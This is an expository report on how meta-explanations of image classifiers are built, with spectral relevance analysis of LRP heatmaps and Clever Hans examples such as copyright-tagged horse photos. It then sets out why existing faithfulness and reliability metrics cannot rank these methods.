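# Evaluating meta-explanation methods: why shared benchmarks are missing and what could replace qualitative judgement

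## What a meta-explanation is and how one is made

A meta-explanation is a statement about how a machine-learning model behaves in general. Analysts build one by aggregating explanations of many single predictions, or by linking parts inside the model to concepts that people have names for. Meta-explanations belong to explainable AI, the field that studies why trained models produce their outputs. Most methods in the field explain one prediction at a time. A meta-explanation based on a collection of horse photographs, by contrast, might be that a classifier recognises them in four ways, two of which rely on features unrelated to horses.

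Such reports matter because a good test score can hide a bad method. Around 1900, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to be able to count. Samek and Müller (2019) recount in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that he got about 90 percent of his answers right by watching the questioner's reactions. Researchers now use the term "Clever Hans strategy" when a model reaches correct answers through a cue that is irrelevant to the task, such as a watermark that happens to appear on the horse pictures. The model does well for as long as the watermark is there. Meta-explanation methods have exposed several such strategies in well-known models. It is much harder to establish whether a given report is right or complete, because an ordinary trained model comes with no known correct explanation to check against, and people decide many steps of the procedure by hand.

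### What one heatmap shows

Meta-explanations are built from attributions. An attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. For images, the features are pixels, and an attribution drawn over the picture in colour is called a heatmap. Attributions can be computed in many ways, but work on meta-explanation has mostly used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied LRP to image classifiers and to networks that play video games.

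A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units, each of which adds up weighted signals from the layer before. LRP runs in the opposite direction. It starts from the output score, say the score for "horse", and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit splits the relevance it holds among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

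Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ and $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to the activation of unit $j$, which typically depends on the activation of $i$ and the weight of the connection. If unit $j$ has a relevance of 0.9, and two units contributed 2 and 1 to its activation, they receive 0.6 and 0.3. Each step preserves the total relevance, so the pixel scores add up to the output the procedure started from, $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$. The rule has several variants, which differ mainly in how much weight they give to positive versus negative contributions.

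Samek and Müller note that the heatmap for a single test image may expose a classifier that relies on a copyright tag, but they also list what heatmaps leave out. A heatmap marks the pixels that mattered without showing whether two regions mattered separately or only in combination. The viewer has to interpret those pixels ("that is the rider's boot") and may get it wrong. A heatmap also covers only one picture, so a bright patch over a watermark does not reveal whether the model uses the watermark in one of every thousand horse pictures or one of every five.

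Looking at thousands of heatmaps would answer that last question in principle, but *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) points out that the work is slow and that its success depends on the viewer's eye and domain knowledge. *Spectral Relevance Analysis*, a short web page from Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute where several of these researchers work, calls the problem "investigator bias".

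### Two kinds of meta-explanation, and two other uses of the word

Samek and Müller use "meta-explanation" for methods that go beyond individual explanations to the general behaviour of a model. Some of these methods aggregate heatmaps, and Samek and Müller give the example of spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced. SpRAy clusters heatmaps, on the idea that a model handled two pictures in the same way if their heatmaps look alike. Samek's 2019 workshop slides, *Meta-Explanations, Interpretable Clustering & Other Recent Developments*, summarise the procedure in three steps: classify, explain, cluster.

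Other methods look for concepts inside the network. Network dissection quantifies which human concepts each hidden unit encodes. Concept activation vectors work with directions instead of single units. An analyst collects one set of images that share a property, such as stripes, and another set without it, runs both through the network up to some layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier's weight vector points in the "more stripes" direction of that layer. The analyst then measures how sensitive a class score is to stripes by how much it changes along this direction.

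Someone has to think of stripes before this method can test for them. Anders and colleagues raise this objection to concept methods in general, because these methods measure the effect of features that people already expect and so are poor at finding unexpected ones. SpRAy is a discovery method, meaning that it proposes biases or strategies that nobody specified in advance. Anders and colleagues combine the two approaches by using concept vectors to check whether a model really responds to a cue that SpRAy has found.

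The literature also uses "meta-explanation" for two quite different things, both concerning a single prediction. One is an explanation that merges the outputs of several attribution methods. *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas, 2022) describes how to make one. The method raises and lowers each feature's value, measures how the model's output changes, and discards any score whose sign does not match that change. In the paper's worked example, three attribution methods score five features. All three scores for the second feature survive, and the merged explanation uses the largest, 1. Only one score for the third feature survives, so the merged explanation uses that score, −0.4.

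In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) measure how much feature $j$ influences the attribution score that feature $i$ receives. For the function $f(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2^2$, the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, assigns the first feature $x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1x_2^2$. Their method splits this score into $x_1$, which is due to the first feature alone, and $\tfrac{1}{2}x_1x_2^2$, which is due to the second feature's influence. This is useful for studying interactions, but it does not describe behaviour over a dataset. From here on, this report uses "meta-explanation" in Samek and Müller's sense.

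### SpRAy step by step

Suppose an analyst wants to know how a model recognises horses. They run LRP on every horse picture, starting from the "horse" output each time, and get one heatmap per picture. Even at this step, the analyst has to choose the attribution method and, with LRP, the variant of the rule.

The next step shrinks all heatmaps to the same small grid. Lapuschkin and colleagues summed the relevance within each cell of a 20 × 20 grid, so every heatmap became a list of 400 numbers. The grid size is also a choice, but it apparently made little difference in their case, since grids with 5, 10 or 50 cells on a side gave qualitatively the same results.

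Then comes a graph of resemblances. Each heatmap is a node, and a link joins two heatmaps if either is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the other. The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 for a linked pair and 0 otherwise. The analyst has to fix the neighbourhood size $k$. Lapuschkin and colleagues followed a standard recommendation and set $k = \log n$ for $n$ heatmaps; with natural logarithms a class of 400 pictures would give each heatmap six neighbours. A common alternative in spectral clustering replaces the yes-or-no links with a graded similarity,

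$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is close to 1 when the heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$ nearly coincide and close to 0 when they have little in common. The width $\sigma$ then plays the part of $k$, and somebody has to choose it as well.

The word "spectral" in the method's name refers to what happens next. Let $W$ be the table of all weights, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix whose entries $d_i$ add up the weights in each row. The graph Laplacian is $L = D - W$. For their experiments Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes:

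$$L_{\text{sym}} = I - D^{-1/2}\,W\,D^{-1/2}$$

(The form $I - D^{-1}W$, also used in the clustering literature, has the same eigenvalues.) An eigenvalue of a matrix $L$ is a number $\lambda$ for which some non-zero vector $v$ satisfies $Lv = \lambda v$. The number of zero eigenvalues of a graph Laplacian equals the number of separate pieces in the graph. Real heatmaps seldom form completely separate groups. Groups joined by a few links produce eigenvalues slightly above zero, followed by a sudden jump. This jump is called the eigengap, and the number of eigenvalues before it indicates the number of clusters.

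A toy case makes this concrete. Take six heatmaps, three with the relevance on the animal and three with the relevance on a watermark, and set $k = 2$. The two nearest neighbours of each heatmap are the other two in its own group, so the weights are 1 within a group and 0 across, and each $d_i$ is 2. For each group, $L_{\text{sym}}$ then contains the block

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

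Multiplying this block by the vector $(1, 1, 1)$ gives zero. Multiplying it by $(1, -1, 0)$ gives 1.5 times the same vector, and so does $(1, 0, -1)$. The two blocks together therefore have the eigenvalues 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5. The gap comes after the second one, which indicates two clusters. (With a graded similarity each heatmap also has similarity 1 to itself. That turns the four values of 1.5 into 1 and leaves the gap where it was.)

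Suppose the analyst now chooses $k = 3$ for the same six heatmaps. Each one needs a third neighbour, which can only come from the other group. If these extra links pair the heatmaps off one to one, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.67, 1, 1, 1.67 and 1.67. The jump after the second eigenvalue falls to 0.33, half the size of the jump after the first, so the spectrum no longer points to two clusters, even though the model and its heatmaps have not changed. A dataset larger than six points would be less sensitive to $k$, but the example shows why the choice matters, especially when the cluster of interest contains only a handful of pictures.

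The gap can also fade because the groups overlap. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with samples from four bell-shaped distributions centred on 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the four smallest eigenvalues are exactly zero. At 0.4 they are no longer all zero, but the gap still clearly indicates four groups. At 0.8 no distinct gap remains.

The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give each heatmap a new set of coordinates. In the first version of the toy case, all three animal heatmaps land on one point and all three watermark heatmaps on another. An ordinary clustering algorithm such as k-means can then group the heatmaps by these coordinates, using the number of clusters the analyst has read off the spectrum. Lapuschkin and colleagues also draw a two-dimensional map of the heatmaps with t-SNE, which places similar items close together. Finally, a person looks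 at the pictures and heatmaps in each cluster and works out what they share.

### Horses with copyright tags and aeroplanes with blue borders

The 2019 study tried all this on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object that researchers had used for years to compare classifiers. It examined a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds statistics about small image patches to a linear classifier, and a deep neural network first trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. Both were scored by average precision, which rewards a model for ranking the pictures that contain a given object above the rest. Overall the network was clearly better, with a mean score of 72.12 percent against 59.99. On horses, however, the network scored 81.60 percent and the Fisher vector classifier 80.45, so by these scores alone the two seemed about equally good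 at detecting horses.

Their heatmaps looked nothing alike. The researchers already knew from inspecting heatmaps by hand that the Fisher vector classifier leaned on a copyright tag, which sits at the bottom of roughly a fifth of the horse pictures, all from one horse-themed online repository. SpRAy recovered the tag without anyone specifying it. The spectrum of the classifier's horse heatmaps had visible gaps after the third and the fourth eigenvalue, and the clusters corresponded to four strategies:

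- detect a horse and rider;
- detect the tag in portrait-format pictures;
- detect wooden hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping;
- detect the tag in landscape-format pictures.

Clustering the photographs themselves did not reveal this. The largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which means the photographs formed one connected group, and the same was true of the neural network's heatmaps. So the structure came from how one particular model used the photographs.

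Lapuschkin and colleagues supported this interpretation with an intervention test, in which an experimenter adds, removes or changes a cue and measures whether the output changes. When they edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified the picture as a horse. These results are strong evidence about the classifier but weaker evidence about SpRAy, because the people who interpreted the clusters already knew about the tag. Later researchers have reused the tag as a test case because it was already known.

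The aeroplane class is a better example of SpRAy's value. The neural network accepts only square inputs, so the researchers had scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the missing strips by copying the pixels at the border. In aeroplane pictures the border is mostly sky, so the strips were plain blue. In the SpRAy analysis, the aeroplane class stood out because it had several large gaps between its smallest eigenvalues, and one small cluster contained heatmaps with relevance along the top and bottom edges. Researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand.

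The researchers tested this new hypothesis by changing the padding. They compared copied borders with mirrored image content, cropping, sky-blue strips, strips in a random colour and random noise. On aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score, random noise most of all. On pictures without aeroplanes, plain strips in a fitting colour raised the score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides, where skies are less informative. The network had evidently learned to treat the padding as a sign of aeroplanes. But most of the relevance in aeroplane pictures lay on the aircraft, and Lapuschkin and colleagues describe the border effect as consistent but not dominant.

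They also report a pattern that the eigenvalues hardly showed. For aeroplanes, the Fisher vector classifier reacted strongly to uniform background in the upper half of the picture. A close look at the t-SNE map revealed this, but an analyst who relied on the eigengap alone might have missed it.

### Ranking a thousand classes

One person can read twenty spectra by eye, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so Anders and colleagues extended SpRAy to handle that many. They draw their two-dimensional maps from the spectral embedding (the eigenvector coordinates) instead of the original similarity graph, so the groups a viewer sees match the clusters the algorithm assigns. They also give each class a separability score so that an analyst can start with the most suspicious classes.

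The score comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares two quantities: how far the centres of the clusters lie from the overall mean, and how widely the members of each cluster scatter around their own centre. In one dimension the idea is simple. The clusters {0, 1} and {9, 10} have centres at 0.5 and 9.5 around an overall mean of 5, so the scatter between clusters is 4.5² + 4.5² = 40.5. The scatter within them is four times 0.5², or 1, and the ratio is 40.5. For {0, 4} and {6, 10} the same sums give 18 and 16, a ratio of about 1.1. Anders and colleagues apply a normalised version of this comparison, $R$, to the spectral embedding. Because nobody knows the right number of clusters in advance, they repeat it for a whole set $\mathbb{K}$ of clusterings and take the mean:

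$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C)$$

A class with a high $\tau$ contains well-separated groups of heatmaps, so the analyst looks at it first. The "laptop" class had a strikingly high $\tau$ because of a large cluster of nearly identical pictures, which showed the same laptop digitally rendered from the same angle on a white background, with different patterns on the lid. In "garbage truck", the pictures in one isolated cluster had the same watermark. "Carton" had two watermarks at once, Chinese characters across the middle and Latin letters in the bottom right corner. In "stole", a class of scarf-like garments, one cluster showed shop mannequins, and much of the relevance was on their heads.

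Nobody had listed any of these cues beforehand, and finding them this way is a real improvement over reading spectra by hand at this scale. But the ranking only sets the order of inspection, because $\tau$ measures how distinct the groups are, and groups can be distinct for harmless reasons.

### What people decide

An analyst who uses SpRAy chooses the attribution rule, the layer, the grid, the neighbourhood size and the number of clusters before seeing any results. Someone then names the clusters and judges them. Some of these decisions matter much more than others.

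The choice of attribution method can hide a strategy altogether, because clustering cannot recover a cue that is missing from the heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues followed networks as they learned the Atari game Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Good players dig a tunnel at the side so that the ball bounces around behind the wall. LRP showed relevance moving onto the tunnel area after about 50 rounds of training. Heatmaps computed from gradients, which measure how the output would change if a pixel changed, never highlighted the tunnel.

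The choice of layer matters because LRP passes through the whole network on its way to the pixels, and an analyst can stop earlier and cluster the relevance of internal units. Anders and colleagues compared the input with several internal layers of VGG16, a widely used image network. "Laptop" separated best at the input, as did "mountain bike", where the telltale cluster had a grey border and a watermark. "Swimming trunks" separated best at the fourth layer. In the researchers' view, simple cues that someone could paste onto a picture stand out at the input, and more complex ones stand out deeper in the network. This pattern rests on a few classes, so it is only a hint about where to look. An analyst who examines only the input may miss the complex cues, but examining every layer means going through many times as many clusters.

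The eigengap can suggest how many clusters to use, but people still have to interpret it. The horse heatmaps had gaps after both the third and the fourth eigenvalue, so three clusters would have been defensible too. When Anders and colleagues compare layers, they avoid choosing one number by averaging over many, from 2 to 32. They still have to choose one when they inspect actual clusters, and they used 32.

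Clustering also leaves a person to name the clusters. Two of the four horse clusters concern the same copyright tag, presumably because it ends up in different cells of the grid once portrait and landscape pictures have the same shape. Whoever writes the summary decides whether the model has four strategies or three. They can also name the wrong cue. Both PASCAL models seemed to find horses more easily in pictures with hurdles, which would suggest the name "hurdle" for both models' strategy, but the heatmaps supported that name only for the Fisher vector classifier. For the neural network, relevance lay on the horse itself, photographed from the front in mid-jump, and on the rider's knees. The heatmaps corrected the guess here, but somebody first had to think of comparing the two models on those pictures.

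The remaining decision, whether a strategy is illegitimate, cannot be made from the heatmaps alone. Anders and colleagues say that it depends on what people expect of the model and on their knowledge of the domain, and that "human judgement is still required for a final decision". In their swimming trunks example, the two clusters that stood out most were valid pictures of trunks. The third consisted of male upper bodies, and they classed it as a Clever Hans strategy because an upper body should not indicate trunks. Hardly anyone would defend relying on a copyright tag, but using water as a sign of boats is harder to judge, because most boats are on water and the cue fails only for the occasional boat on a trailer.

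Games make the difficulty clearer, because the score leaves no doubt about success. Lapuschkin and colleagues analysed a network that plays Atari's Video Pinball. It had learned to nudge the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely, and its heatmaps showed that it ignored the flippers. The researchers concede that this is a rational way to score points, but they compare it to cheating because a real pinball machine would tilt after a few strong shoves. They describe the Breakout tunnel, which also exploits what the game permits, as an advanced strategy that human players use too.

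## Why existing yardsticks cannot rank these methods

Two analysts who make different choices can end up with different reports about the same model. To judge which report is better, or which method tends to produce better ones, they need a yardstick, meaning a procedure that gives more accurate reports higher scores. Researchers developed most of the candidate procedures for other purposes, which makes them less suited to this one.

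### Agreement with an earlier finding

The easiest way to try out a new method is to run it on a case where the finding is already known. The copyright tag on the PASCAL VOC horse pictures has become a popular test case. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (Bykov, Müller and colleagues, 2020) uses it to demonstrate Bayesian LRP, which gives each pixel a range of scores instead of a single score.

Bayesian LRP treats a network's weights as uncertain. It draws many slightly different versions of the network, for instance by switching off units at random, and runs LRP on each, which gives every pixel a list of relevance scores. If the 5th percentile of that list is positive, the pixel had positive relevance in about 95 percent of the versions. The researchers trained a VGG16 network on PASCAL VOC 2007 and explained its "horse" output for a picture with a watermark in the bottom left corner. The watermark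 was still relevant at the 5th percentile, and they concluded that their method allowed them to "confirm the clever Hans effect in our network". In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) developed the approach further and reached the same conclusion from the heatmaps of two horse pictures.

"Confirm" is a strong word here. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, while their neural network hardly reacted to its removal. The two Bayesian papers explain a different neural network, so the famous finding is not about their model, and the nearest earlier result for a neural network points the other way. Their VGG16 may well have learned to use the tag, since networks trained differently on the same pictures can pick up different cues, but the 2020 paper does not test this by removing the tag and measuring the output.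 The 95 percent figure shows only that LRP gives much the same result for many versions of the network. That would also happen if LRP tended to put relevance on sharp-edged lettering whether or not a network used it.

SpRAy's clusters also have a more practical use as substitutes for true group labels, which real datasets rarely include. Many methods for correcting a Clever Hans model need a group label for each picture, giving its class and cue, for example "horse, with watermark". Group DRO uses these labels to train the model to reduce its error on whichever group it currently handles worst. Deep feature reweighting also needs them, because it retrains the last layer on a small set in which every group is equally common.

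Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five correction methods on image tasks. They ran each method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels derived from SpRAy's clusters. They chose SpRAy because, apart from manual annotation, they knew of "no broadly suitable alternative". They built the biased datasets themselves, so they could avoid circularity by checking SpRAy's labels against the true ones, and they found that SpRAy struggled with complex features and very small groups. When nobody has the true labels for a dataset, an analyst testing a new discovery method on it has little except SpRAy's clusters to compare it with.

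The argument that such a comparison is circular runs as follows:

1. Agreement with a reference is evidence of accuracy only if the reference is accurate, or at least goes wrong for different reasons than the method under test.
2. The reference came from LRP heatmaps that people clustered and interpreted.
3. The new method also starts from LRP heatmaps, or from other attributions with some of the same weaknesses, and the people who interpret its results know what the earlier study reported.
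4. A flaw in LRP, or in the way people read heatmaps, can therefore put the same mistake into both.

If this is right, two methods may agree because both are correct or because they share an error. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a model uses five strategies, A to E. An older method reported A, B and X, where X is a false discovery, a strategy the model does not use. A new method finds all five real strategies and nothing else. Scored against the older report, the new method recovers only two of the three items and appears to make three mistakes, while a copy of the older method would get a perfect score.

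The argument's strength depends on the third premise. It applies fully to Bayesian LRP, which is LRP run many times. It is weaker for a method based on concept vectors, which need no relevance scores. If such a method and SpRAy pointed to the same cue, their agreement would be stronger evidence, although human interpreters could still bias both towards the same answer.

There is also a good defence of the horse pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran intervention tests on the tag that use only the model's output, without heatmaps. The reference therefore rests on the model's behaviour, so the second premise no longer holds for this cue in this classifier.

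This does break the circle, but only for a single case. The result is pass or fail, and any reasonable method will find the tag, so the test cannot separate good methods from very good ones. It also provides no complete list of the classifier's strategies, so it cannot penalise a method for missing the others or inventing some. Developers know the answer in advance and can adjust the grid or the percentile until their method finds the tag. Anyone who moves to another model has to repeat the intervention there, although for the VGG16 networks this would only mean painting over the watermark and checking whether the "horse" score falls.

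### Scores for single heatmaps

A more general approach is to grade the heatmaps and hope that the grade also holds for the meta-explanation. Researchers mostly want to measure faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the model computes rather than how plausible it looks. The standard tools are perturbation tests, which damage the parts of an input that a heatmap marks as relevant and record how the model's output changes.

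Pixel flipping is the best-known version. It takes in a picture, its heatmap and the trained model. As Bykov and colleagues describe the procedure in their 2020 paper, it first ranks the pixels from most to least relevant. It then overwrites them one after another in that order, with zeros or random values, and notes the model's score after every step. Researchers average the resulting curves over many test pictures. The steeper the fall, the better the heatmap. To get a single number, one can average the drop over the first $K$ steps,

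$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\right]$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the picture after $k$ changes.

Pixel flipping removes parts of an image in the order a heatmap ranks them and measures the average drop in the model's score. A crude horse detector might add 6 points for a copyright tag, 3 for a rider and 1 for grass, so a picture with all three scores 10. If a heatmap ranks them correctly, the tag is removed first, then the rider, then the grass. The score falls to 4, 1 and 0, so the drops from 10 are 6, 9 and 10, with an average of 8.3. A heatmap that looks more plausible might rank the rider first, the grass second and the tag last. The score then falls to 7, 6 and 0, and the average drop is only 5.7. Pixel flipping therefore favours the correct heatmap, even though that heatmap exposes an unwanted cue, and this makes it useful for finding Clever Hans strategies.

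Pixel-flipping also gives Bayesian LRP some support that does not depend on the horse example. On 1,000 MNIST handwritten digits and 300 ImageNet pictures, the cautious 5th-percentile heatmaps identified the most important pixels better than ordinary LRP, especially among the first 12 percent of pixels flipped. The researchers did not report a pixel-flipping score for the horses.

The test has weaknesses even when used for its original purpose. Overwriting pixels creates pictures unlike any the model has seen, and the model reacts to the new pixels as well as to the loss of the old ones. Samek and Müller repeat the advice to use untargeted changes, such as uniform noise, to keep the comparison between explanation methods fair. For the aeroplane network that had learned to rely on blue borders, flipping pixels to sky blue could distort the result, because it would remove one cue while adding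 another.

Redundant cues are also a problem. If either the tag or the horse is enough for a full score, removing only one changes nothing, so the early part of the curve stays flat even when the heatmap is good. Samek and Müller add that pixel flipping cannot be the only criterion, because a method could optimize for it directly. Their example is occlusion, which masks parts of the input and measures the drop in score, but does worse than LRP by other criteria.

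The pointing game checks whether the single most relevant point in a heatmap lies inside the object's outline, which a person has usually drawn. The score is the share of pictures with a hit. Samek and Müller point out that this assumes a model recognises an object mainly by the object itself, which a Clever Hans model does not do.

A model might rely on the copyright tag when a horse picture has one, as about a fifth do, and on the horse in the rest. If a heatmap scores a hit by highlighting the horse, perfectly faithful heatmaps would score about 80 percent. A useless method that always highlights the horse, whatever the model does, would score 100 percent. The faithful method loses points on the pictures where the model relies on the tag, which are the ones the analyst needs to see.

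Other localisation scores make the same assumption. Bykov and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, used one called relevance mass accuracy, which is the share of positive relevance that falls on the object:

$$\text{MA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in O} R_i}{\sum_{i \in I} R_i}$$

Here $O$ is the set of pixels on the object and $I$ the set of all pixels. They also used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well relevance separates object pixels from the rest; random heatmaps get 0.5. The assumption was reasonable for their main test because the digits were on randomly chosen photographic backgrounds, which don't help in recognising a digit.

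Even so, the two scores ranked the heatmaps differently. For an ensemble of 100 networks, the cautious 5th-percentile heatmaps placed 99.99 percent of their relevance on the digit but had an AUC of only 0.16. The generous 95th-percentile heatmaps placed 77 percent of their relevance on the digit and had an AUC of 0.88. The cautious heatmaps mark few pixels, nearly all of them on the digit, while the generous ones cover the digit and spill over its edges. On the horse pictures, both scores would penalise a heatmap for relevance on the watermark, although the paper presents that relevance as a success.

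Even a perfect faithfulness score for heatmaps would not measure the quality of a meta-explanation. Suppose three analysts have the same 100 faithful heatmaps from a horse classifier, 80 with the relevance on the horse and 20 with it on a tag at the lower edge. The first analyst clusters them and reports "horse" and "copyright tag". The second gets the same two clusters but overlooks the faint lettering and reports "horse" and "grass in the foreground". The third sets the number of clusters to one and reports "horse". Only the first report is right, but all three have the same average heatmap score because they use the same heatmaps. Any score that depends on the heatmaps alone will miss every mistake an analyst makes after computing them.

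### How distinct the clusters are

Cluster statistics do at least depend on the clustering. The eigengap uses the similarity graph, the separability score of Anders and colleagues uses the spectral embedding, and both measure how distinct the groups of heatmaps are. Neither measures whether the model's output depends on whatever separates the groups, as a very small example can show.

Suppose a model scores 1 for any picture that contains a ball, wherever the ball is, and 0 for any other picture. Three pictures have the ball on the far left and three have it on the far right. A faithful heatmap puts all its relevance on the ball, so on a grid of four cells in a row, three heatmaps are $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and three are $(0, 0, 0, 1)$. With two nearest neighbours each, they form the same graph as the six heatmaps in the earlier toy case, with eigenvalues 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5. The clear gap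 after the second eigenvalue indicates two strategies, but the model has only one. If the ball moves from left to right, the heatmap moves to the other cluster while the output stays at 1.

The opposite error is just as easy to produce. Suppose another model accepts either a copyright tag or a date stamp, and both always sit in the bottom left corner. All six heatmaps are then $(1, 0, 0, 0)$. With graded similarities, every entry in the table of weights is 1, and the normalised Laplacian has the eigenvalues 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The gap comes after the first eigenvalue, so the statistic indicates a single strategy. The model has two, as an experimenter could show by erasing the tag from some pictures and the stamp from others.

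A person who looked at the pictures would notice the ball at once, and probably the stamp as well. The statistics are therefore adequate for what Anders and colleagues used them to do, which was to decide which of 1,000 classes to inspect first. They fail as a yardstick because they would score a misleading report with crisp clusters above a correct one with blurred clusters. An analyst can also change the result without touching the model, as when a third neighbour shrank the gap in the toy case. Methods that produce no clusters get no score.

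A 2021 paper on Bayesian networks is a less obvious case. Bykov and colleagues applied SpRAy's clustering to many heatmaps of the same picture of a pair of trousers, each from a different sampled version of the network. They interpreted each of the seven resulting clusters as a decision-making pattern and used the cluster's size to measure the pattern's importance. This is a sensible hypothesis to test, but the clusters do not establish that there are seven patterns. The heatmaps showed gradients, which can vary between versions of a network for reasons that have little to do with which features the versions rely on.

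### Testing the scores themselves

Some researchers now study which of these many scores can be trusted. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, call this meta-evaluation. The term means evaluating a method of evaluation and is unrelated to meta-explanations. Their opening example is a network that recognises digits on photographic backgrounds. Two scores intended to measure faithfulness are used to rank the same three attribution methods, and plain gradients come first under one score and last under the other.

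Nobody can check directly which score is right. An experimenter can check a prediction against a label, but nobody has labels for explanations, or for the scores computed from them. Hedström and colleagues call this the Challenge of Unverifiability. They conclude that without ground truth we cannot establish a score's validity, meaning whether it measures what it should, but we can still test its reliability. A reliable score should hardly change when someone disturbs the picture or the network slightly, and should change a lot when the disturbance is destructive.

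Their framework, MetaQuantus, turns these two demands into tests. For a slight disturbance of the picture, it adds random noise between −0.001 and 0.001 to the pixels; for a destructive one, noise between 0 and 1. In a separate test it disturbs the network by multiplying each weight by a random number centred on 1, with a spread setting of 0.001 or 2.0. A slight disturbance must leave the predicted class as it was, and a destructive one must change it. The framework then calculates four numbers between 0 and 1 for each score:

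- how similar the distribution of values remains after slight disturbances;
- how different it becomes after destructive ones;
- how often the score still ranks the explanation methods in the same order after slight disturbances;
- how often its values get worse after destructive ones.

The average of the four is the meta-consistency of the score, and 1 is the best possible result.

Hedström and colleagues applied this check to ten scores on ImageNet, and none came near 1. Pixel flipping did best with 0.698, almost the same as a test that randomises the network's parameters (0.697). The pointing game got 0.537. Faithfulness correlation, which is meant to measure the same property as pixel flipping, came last with 0.480.

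The component scores reveal more than their averages. When the researchers disturbed the network's weights, the four numbers for the pointing game were 0.868, 0.102, 0.935 and 0.026. Its score was very stable under slight disturbances, but it got worse in under 3 percent of comparisons after destructive ones. This is presumably in part because a hit-or-miss score often has no room to fall, but a score that hardly changes when the model is wrecked cannot be measuring much about the model.

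The first of the four numbers in each total is an average p-value, which is about 0.5 when nothing systematic has changed. Most of the ten scores did land near 0.5 on this number, so a total well below 1 is partly a product of the formula. A bigger limitation, which Hedström and colleagues acknowledge, is that a score could be reliable even if it consistently ranks the wrong heatmaps highest. MetaQuantus also deals only with attribution methods. An analyst could adapt the idea to SpRAy, for example by adding faint noise to the photographs and checking whether the clusters survive, but this would test only whether a report is stable, not whether it is correct.

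Klein, Lüth and colleagues' *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* introduces LATEC, a large benchmark that applies 20 metrics to 17 methods that produce heatmaps or their three-dimensional equivalents. Eleven of the metrics concern faithfulness, six robustness (whether small changes leave the explanation stable) and three complexity (whether the explanation is concise). The benchmark covers ordinary images, volumes such as medical scans, and point clouds, with three datasets and three network designs for each. Three of the methods work only on transformers, which are one of the three designs. Each image or volume dataset therefore has 45 combinations of method and network, and each point cloud dataset has 36 because three methods do not apply to point clouds. Across all datasets and metrics, this gives 7,560 combinations.

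Klein and colleagues tested whether metrics for the same property agree on a method's rank. For each method and setting, they checked whether the ranks from different metrics were significantly closer together than random ranks would be. At their threshold, random ranks would pass this test about 10 percent of the time. On images, the metrics' ranks passed 51 percent of the time on average across all methods, with 44 percent for faithfulness, 40 percent for robustness and 100 percent for complexity. For four of the 17 methods, including occlusion, the average was only about 27 percent.

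Occlusion ranked anywhere from 2nd to 16th out of 17 across the eleven faithfulness metrics for images. It came 16th under pixel flipping and 3rd under region perturbation, which changes patches instead of single pixels. Samek and Müller's worry that occlusion directly targets what the perturbation test measures thus seems justified for region perturbation but not for pixel flipping. A researcher who reported only one of these two metrics could present occlusion as one of the best methods or one of the worst.

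Agreement between metrics doesn't show that they are valid either, because metrics with a common flaw will agree with one another. The three complexity metrics agreed everywhere, but Klein and colleagues distrust them as measures of complexity. All three treat every pixel separately, so they score scattered single pixels better than a compact bright region that a person would find easier to read. The horse watermark is an example of the same problem in another setting.

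LRP has a mean rank of 12.5 out of 17 for faithfulness on images in LATEC, and only two methods do worse. Yet Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to find both the copyright tag and the aeroplane borders, and intervention tests supported both findings. These results are compatible because LATEC used other models, and because SpRAy sums the relevance over the cells of a coarse grid before it compares anything. The clustering therefore needs relevance only in roughly the right place, and the exact order of the pixels matters little. DeepLIFT SHAP has the best mean rank for faithfulness on images, at 4.8, but the ranking does not help to predict whether replacing LRP with it would improve the clusters.

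LATEC also compares methods only with one another. Klein and colleagues say they do not assess how faithful any individual method is, so the top-ranked of the 17 methods could still be unfaithful.

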